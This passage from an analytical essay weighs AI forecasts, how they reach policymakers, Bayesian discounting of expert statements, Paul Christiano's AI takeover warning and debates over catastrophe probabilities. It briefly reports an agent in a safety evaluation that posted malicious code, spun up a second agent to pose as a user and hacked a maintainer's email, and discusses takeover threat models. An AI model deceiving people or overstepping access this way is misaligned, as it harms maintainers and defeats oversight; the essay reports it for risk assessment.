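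The claim about "almost everyone" depends on the questions and the dates. Todd chose the questions, and most of them are about benchmarks and AI companies' revenue. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on four of five benchmarks and too high on the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, where the *AI 2027* figure was also too high. All of Todd's results come from one period of unusually fast progress. A group that always leans the same way will look accurate whenever events go that way, as liberal pundits did in the 2008 election.

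Todd's comparison is weakest for company leaders. The superforecasters and experts gave numbers on fixed questions, while the leaders chose their own subjects and often said "may" or "probably". Nobody asked them to forecast FrontierMath scores, so their lead over the superforecasters could come from answering different questions.

The six-to-18-month rule is also very lenient, since it allows a prediction to take three times as long as predicted. Tripling the time allowed for the longer predictions would move the deadline to the end of 2027 for Altman's prediction about agents, 2029 for Musk's about superhuman AI, and 2031 for Hinton's about radiologists. Of these predictions, only Amodei's 90% has passed its extended deadline, which was September 2026. It may well have come true at Anthropic by then, but no reliable count exists for the whole industry.

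The rule still usefully describes the size of the error. Taking six months to mean six to 18 means assuming that progress runs at 33% to 100% of the predicted pace, and the 65 to 75% for *AI 2027* falls inside that range. Two separate sets of optimistic predictions were thus right about the direction of progress but wrong about the timing, with events in *AI 2027* taking roughly a third to a half longer than predicted. A planner who ignored these predictions would have made a larger mistake about mathematics and coding than one who believed them and added some time.

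### Capability and adoption

Brooks attributes part of the disagreement between the sceptics and the enthusiasts to a common assumption that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes in the whole economy move at the same speed. He says their speeds are very different. Sorting the predictions by whether they concern what AI can do or how widely people use it gives a clearer pattern than sorting them by who made them.

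| Prediction | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | Capability | Right |
| Schmidt: rapid progress in mathematics | Capability | Right |
| Marcus: Schmidt's forecast is "pure fantasy" | Capability | Wrong |
| Musk: smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Capability | Wrong |
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Adoption | Right only for programming |
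| Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | Adoption | Almost certainly right |
| Marcus: AI replaces less than 10% of workers in 2025 | Jobs | Right |
| Todd: no large effect on GDP or employment by now | Jobs | Right |

The enthusiasts' predictions about capability were more accurate than their predictions about adoption and jobs, while the reverse was true for the sceptics. One reason is that a company can test a new capability in its own laboratory, while adoption depends on customers, regulators and the parts of a job that the machine can't do. Radiologists and Waymo's remote staff, for example, were still needed after the technology had become good at the main task. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, predicted early in 2025 that agents would bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, but Newport reports that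 nothing like it happened that year.

The exception is programming, where AI did spread quickly. The work happens entirely on a computer, tests can often show whether the code runs, and the first users were the engineers who built the tools. Cherny expected other computer work to look the same soon, which assumes that these advantages are unimportant.

Revenue doesn't fit the pattern either. It measures adoption, yet it grew faster than the superforecasters expected and faster than *AI 2027* projected. Only Todd's median forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, now looks too high. AI companies' revenue is still a tiny share of the economy, so a prediction about their sales is poor evidence for a prediction about jobs, even when the same person makes both.

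## How much weight should AI strategy debates give to informal predictions?

Officials who make AI policy read press digests, meet company leaders and invite experts to hearings, so predictions that nobody has scored can influence budgets and laws. A reader deciding how much weight to give such a prediction can ask how likely the speaker was to make it even if it was false.

### How predictions reach officials

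The Council of the European Union's research team publishes a digest of 35 outlooks for 2026, including those of the Financial Times, The Economist, Forrester and Vox. The digest supplements the team's own annual outlook on the conditions EU leaders and ministers will face, and carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. When a prediction comes from a single outlook, the team names it. The team gives no source for its remark that AI hype seems to have "already peaked", so the remark presumably reflects several outlooks. It credits only the journal Nature with the suggestion that AI could soon make its first major breakthroughs on its own. Nature's suggestion was more useful, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that year. This is only one example, but several outlooks can easily share the same mistaken mood.

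A prediction can also be stated more confidently as it moves towards policy. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). In May she told the EU's annual budget conference that "we expect this to happen already next year", and that the next budget would have to respond fast (*President of European Commission expects human level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties said she had relied on remarks by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang (The National (2025)). More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement and seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).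 Her prediction looks better now than it did then, but the scientists objected to the evidence for it. Tech Policy Press' *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* makes a similar complaint about Germany's digital minister, who endorsed Huang in a speech claiming that machines now surpass human intelligence.

In the United States, experts often speak to legislators directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI companies could automate their whole research process "any year now". He personally guessed there was about a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Two weeks earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a private briefing for senators with Geoffrey Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and the physicist Max Tegmark (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI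 dangers*). A week after the briefing, lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This sequence shows how close expert opinion can be to legislation, though it doesn't show that the briefing caused the bill.

### Weighing a single statement

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will handle most customer-service calls in their country by the end of 2028. Then somebody predicts that it will. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in two steps:

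ratio = chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false

new odds = old odds × ratio

A 20% chance that a prediction is true corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If a call-centre manager would make the prediction 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. Multiplying the original odds by 2 gives new odds of 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

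Suppose instead that the speaker runs a company that sells call-handling software and would make the prediction 88% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.1, the new odds are 0.275, and the probability rises only to about 22%. The executive may know more about the technology than the manager does, but would be almost as likely to make the prediction if it were false.

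An executive's statement that the software won't be ready is much more informative than a statement that it will be. If the executive has a 1% chance of saying it won't be ready when it will be, and a 10% chance of saying so when it won't be, the ratio is 0.1 and the reader's estimate that it will be ready falls from 20% to about 2%. A conflict of interest therefore makes a statement weaker evidence when it serves the interest and stronger evidence when it goes against it.

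It is harder to tell whether AI companies gain or lose by warning about their own products. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*). A warning may advertise how powerful a product is, but it may also invite regulation that would hurt sales. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who told an IMF audience that month to expect rapid change, acknowledged that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*). Clark was honest about this, but his audience still can't tell from it how much to discount the speech.

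A track record can replace guesses about the ratio, but a hit rate is not enough. Suppose a commentator's past covers 100 similar events, of which 20 happened. The commentator had predicted 12 of those 20 and also 16 of the 80 that didn't happen. The hit rate is 12 out of 28, or 43%, which looks poor. But the ratio is

(12 ÷ 20) ÷ (16 ÷ 80) = 3,

which is better than the call-centre manager's. When a record covers very similar predictions, the reader can skip the ratio and start from the hit rate. For a new dated promise from Elon Musk, that would be about 16%.

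Vague wording brings the likelihood ratio towards 1, because a speaker can say "AI could transform medicine" in almost any future. It can also lead readers to update on the wrong event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people mean by AI "timelines", including the arrival of a particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Defence readers who saw the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) read that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, which concerns only the arrival of a capability.

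### When several experts say the same thing

If five experts independently make a statement with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 32, which raises a 20% estimate to 89%. If the other four are mostly repeating the first, each might contribute a ratio of only 1.05. The combined ratio is then about 2.4, which raises the estimate to 38%.

Many of the AI predictions of November 2026 drew on the same METR finding, so a reader who counts each one as separate evidence counts that finding several times. Early that month, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that many people then reconsidered their timelines, and thinks they should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the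 same speedup.

The experts' predictions still add information if each expert interpreted METR's finding separately, and their conclusions did differ. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), the economist argues that people are updating too quickly. The *AI 2027* team had put a 35–65% chance on AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive work by the end of 2027. Tadepalli replies that METR measured only how fast AI research is speeding up. Other fields may need data that AI companies can't quickly collect, which METR didn't measure.

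### Paul Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". His prediction has a deadline but no numerical probability, and Field (2026) reported it in that form to readers of Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*.

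According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano defined a takeover in the lecture as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that government action would lower it. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

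These figures are compatible. If the risk is 10% in the first year and 50% over three, it must average about 25% a year over the next two, and Christiano said that much of the risk lies further out. But the 50% is conditional on maximum speed, while the 10% allows for some caution. He gave no probability that governments or companies will slow down, so his overall three-year estimate is unknown.

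A grader would need several more details:

| Christiano's claim | His figure | What a grader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by November 2029 | About 50% at full speed | A rule for what counts as full speed, and a test for takeover that people could still apply |
| Takeover by November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% | A single number and the same test |
| Superintelligence by November 2027 | About one in three if nobody slows down | A list of tasks and a level of performance |
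| Time to fix AI companies' security | At least months, possibly six to 12 | An outside audit against a published standard |

Even a perfectly worded question would be a weak test of his judgment. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, a 50% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.25 and a 1% forecast 0.0001, but a single outcome can't show which estimate was better. If a takeover does happen, probably nobody will be scoring forecasts. The claims about superintelligence and security are better tests because their deadlines are earlier and people will still be able to check them.

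Christiano has worked on AI safety for years, so he might well give such a warning in many futures where no takeover happens. But he has also become more alarmed, which counts for more than repeating an old view. In September he spoke only of "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His call for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better would also constrain OpenAI. If these considerations give the warning alone a likelihood ratio of 2, a reader who started at 5% would move to about 10%. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of 19, which is far too much to give any one person's opinion on an unprecedented event.

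Debates can give more weight to the reasons behind the warning, because other people can check them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the lecture, he described an Anthropic agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainer got in its way, it created a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email.

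That incident is good evidence that current models sometimes deceive people to finish a task. It is much weaker evidence that a future model would try to gain lasting control, or would succeed. Christiano's security claims don't depend on either prediction, and would justify better protection even if takeover were very unlikely.

His figures also help to locate disagreements. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence first, then at full speed

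chance of takeover given superintelligence > 0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 30%,

since he put the full-speed risk well above 10%. A reader who accepts 30% for that step but gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving within the year ends up at 1.5%. Tadepalli's argument bears on whether superintelligence arrives, while the story of the deceptive agent bears on what happens afterwards.

### Should governments use probabilities of AI catastrophe?

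In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not rely on these estimates because forecasters have no sound way to justify them. Insurers estimate risk from past accidents, but nothing like human extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

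A good track record doesn't solve this, they argue, because exaggerating tiny risks barely hurts a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better using the log score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

Those totals assume that the two answer different questions, so that luck on ordinary events hides the difference. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. On those, the better forecaster gains about 0.000033 per question in Brier score, while luck typically moves the difference by 0.00058. Being 95% sure of the right ranking would therefore take about

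(1.645 × 0.00058 ÷ 0.000033)² ≈ 800

rare questions. This is a weaker barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but their conclusion survives it. Nobody can collect 800 settled questions that resemble human extinction, and the 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not meet this standard. Numerical estimates can mislead officials too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% estimate of AI doom as optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower.

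The usual reply is that any decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. A policy is worth its cost if the risk is above

break-even risk = cost ÷ (loss from catastrophe × share of the risk removed).

Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. With invented costs and effects, two policies compare like this:

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk |
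|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on AI companies' security | $1 billion | 5% | 0.02% |
| One-year halt to frontier AI development | $1 trillion | 20% | 5% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% should support the security checks and oppose the halt, while someone who puts it at 10% should support both, so the exact probability hardly matters for the checks. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* makes the more general point that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of dangerous technology within a decade justifies precautions, but does not specify which ones.

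Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong objection to simple versions of this arithmetic. If the loss includes all the people who might ever live, the break-even risk falls almost to zero, and any policy can be justified, whatever its downsides. They also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. If they are right, a halt would remove a negative share of the risk, and no level of risk could justify it. The dispute is then mostly about what a halt would do, and better estimates of the risk would not settle it.

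Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One commenter on their essay replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, and asked whether policies shouldn't work in that case too. This is a fair objection. Outside security checks might help in both cases, but accepting only policies worth having at negligible risk means assuming that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, and that comparison is also a prediction.

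### Forecasters, insiders or both

Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects because people can score them within a few years. For these questions, a good starting point is the median forecast of people whose past predictions have been scored, shifted towards faster progress because structured forecasts of AI have usually underestimated its speed. Insiders also deserve some weight because they see unreleased systems. Todd would allow for progress taking up to three times as long as company leaders predict.

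The two groups now disagree widely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall. Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence by November 2027. Part of the gap comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI. The panel also answered in the spring, before the Navier–Stokes solution and METR's report. Averaging the two figures would make little sense, but asking the same people both groups' questions would show how much of the disagreement is real.

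On unprecedented events, neither group has a relevant track record, so their arguments matter more than their numerical predictions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus discusses Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and warned on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at those companies think, but regards some of Coxon's other claims as speculation outside his expertise. This distinction is useful for judging other insiders too. Christiano knows training methods, so he is a better witness on whether models game their grading than on how governments will respond.

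People can disagree about a probability and still agree about what to do. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

Legislators could learn more from such witnesses by asking each for a probability with a date, the facts they have observed themselves, and something they expect to happen within a year if they are right. Kokotajlo gave the Senate a probability and a date. A senator could then have asked what share of Anthropic's research AI would be doing by September 2027 if automation by the end of 2028 was on course.
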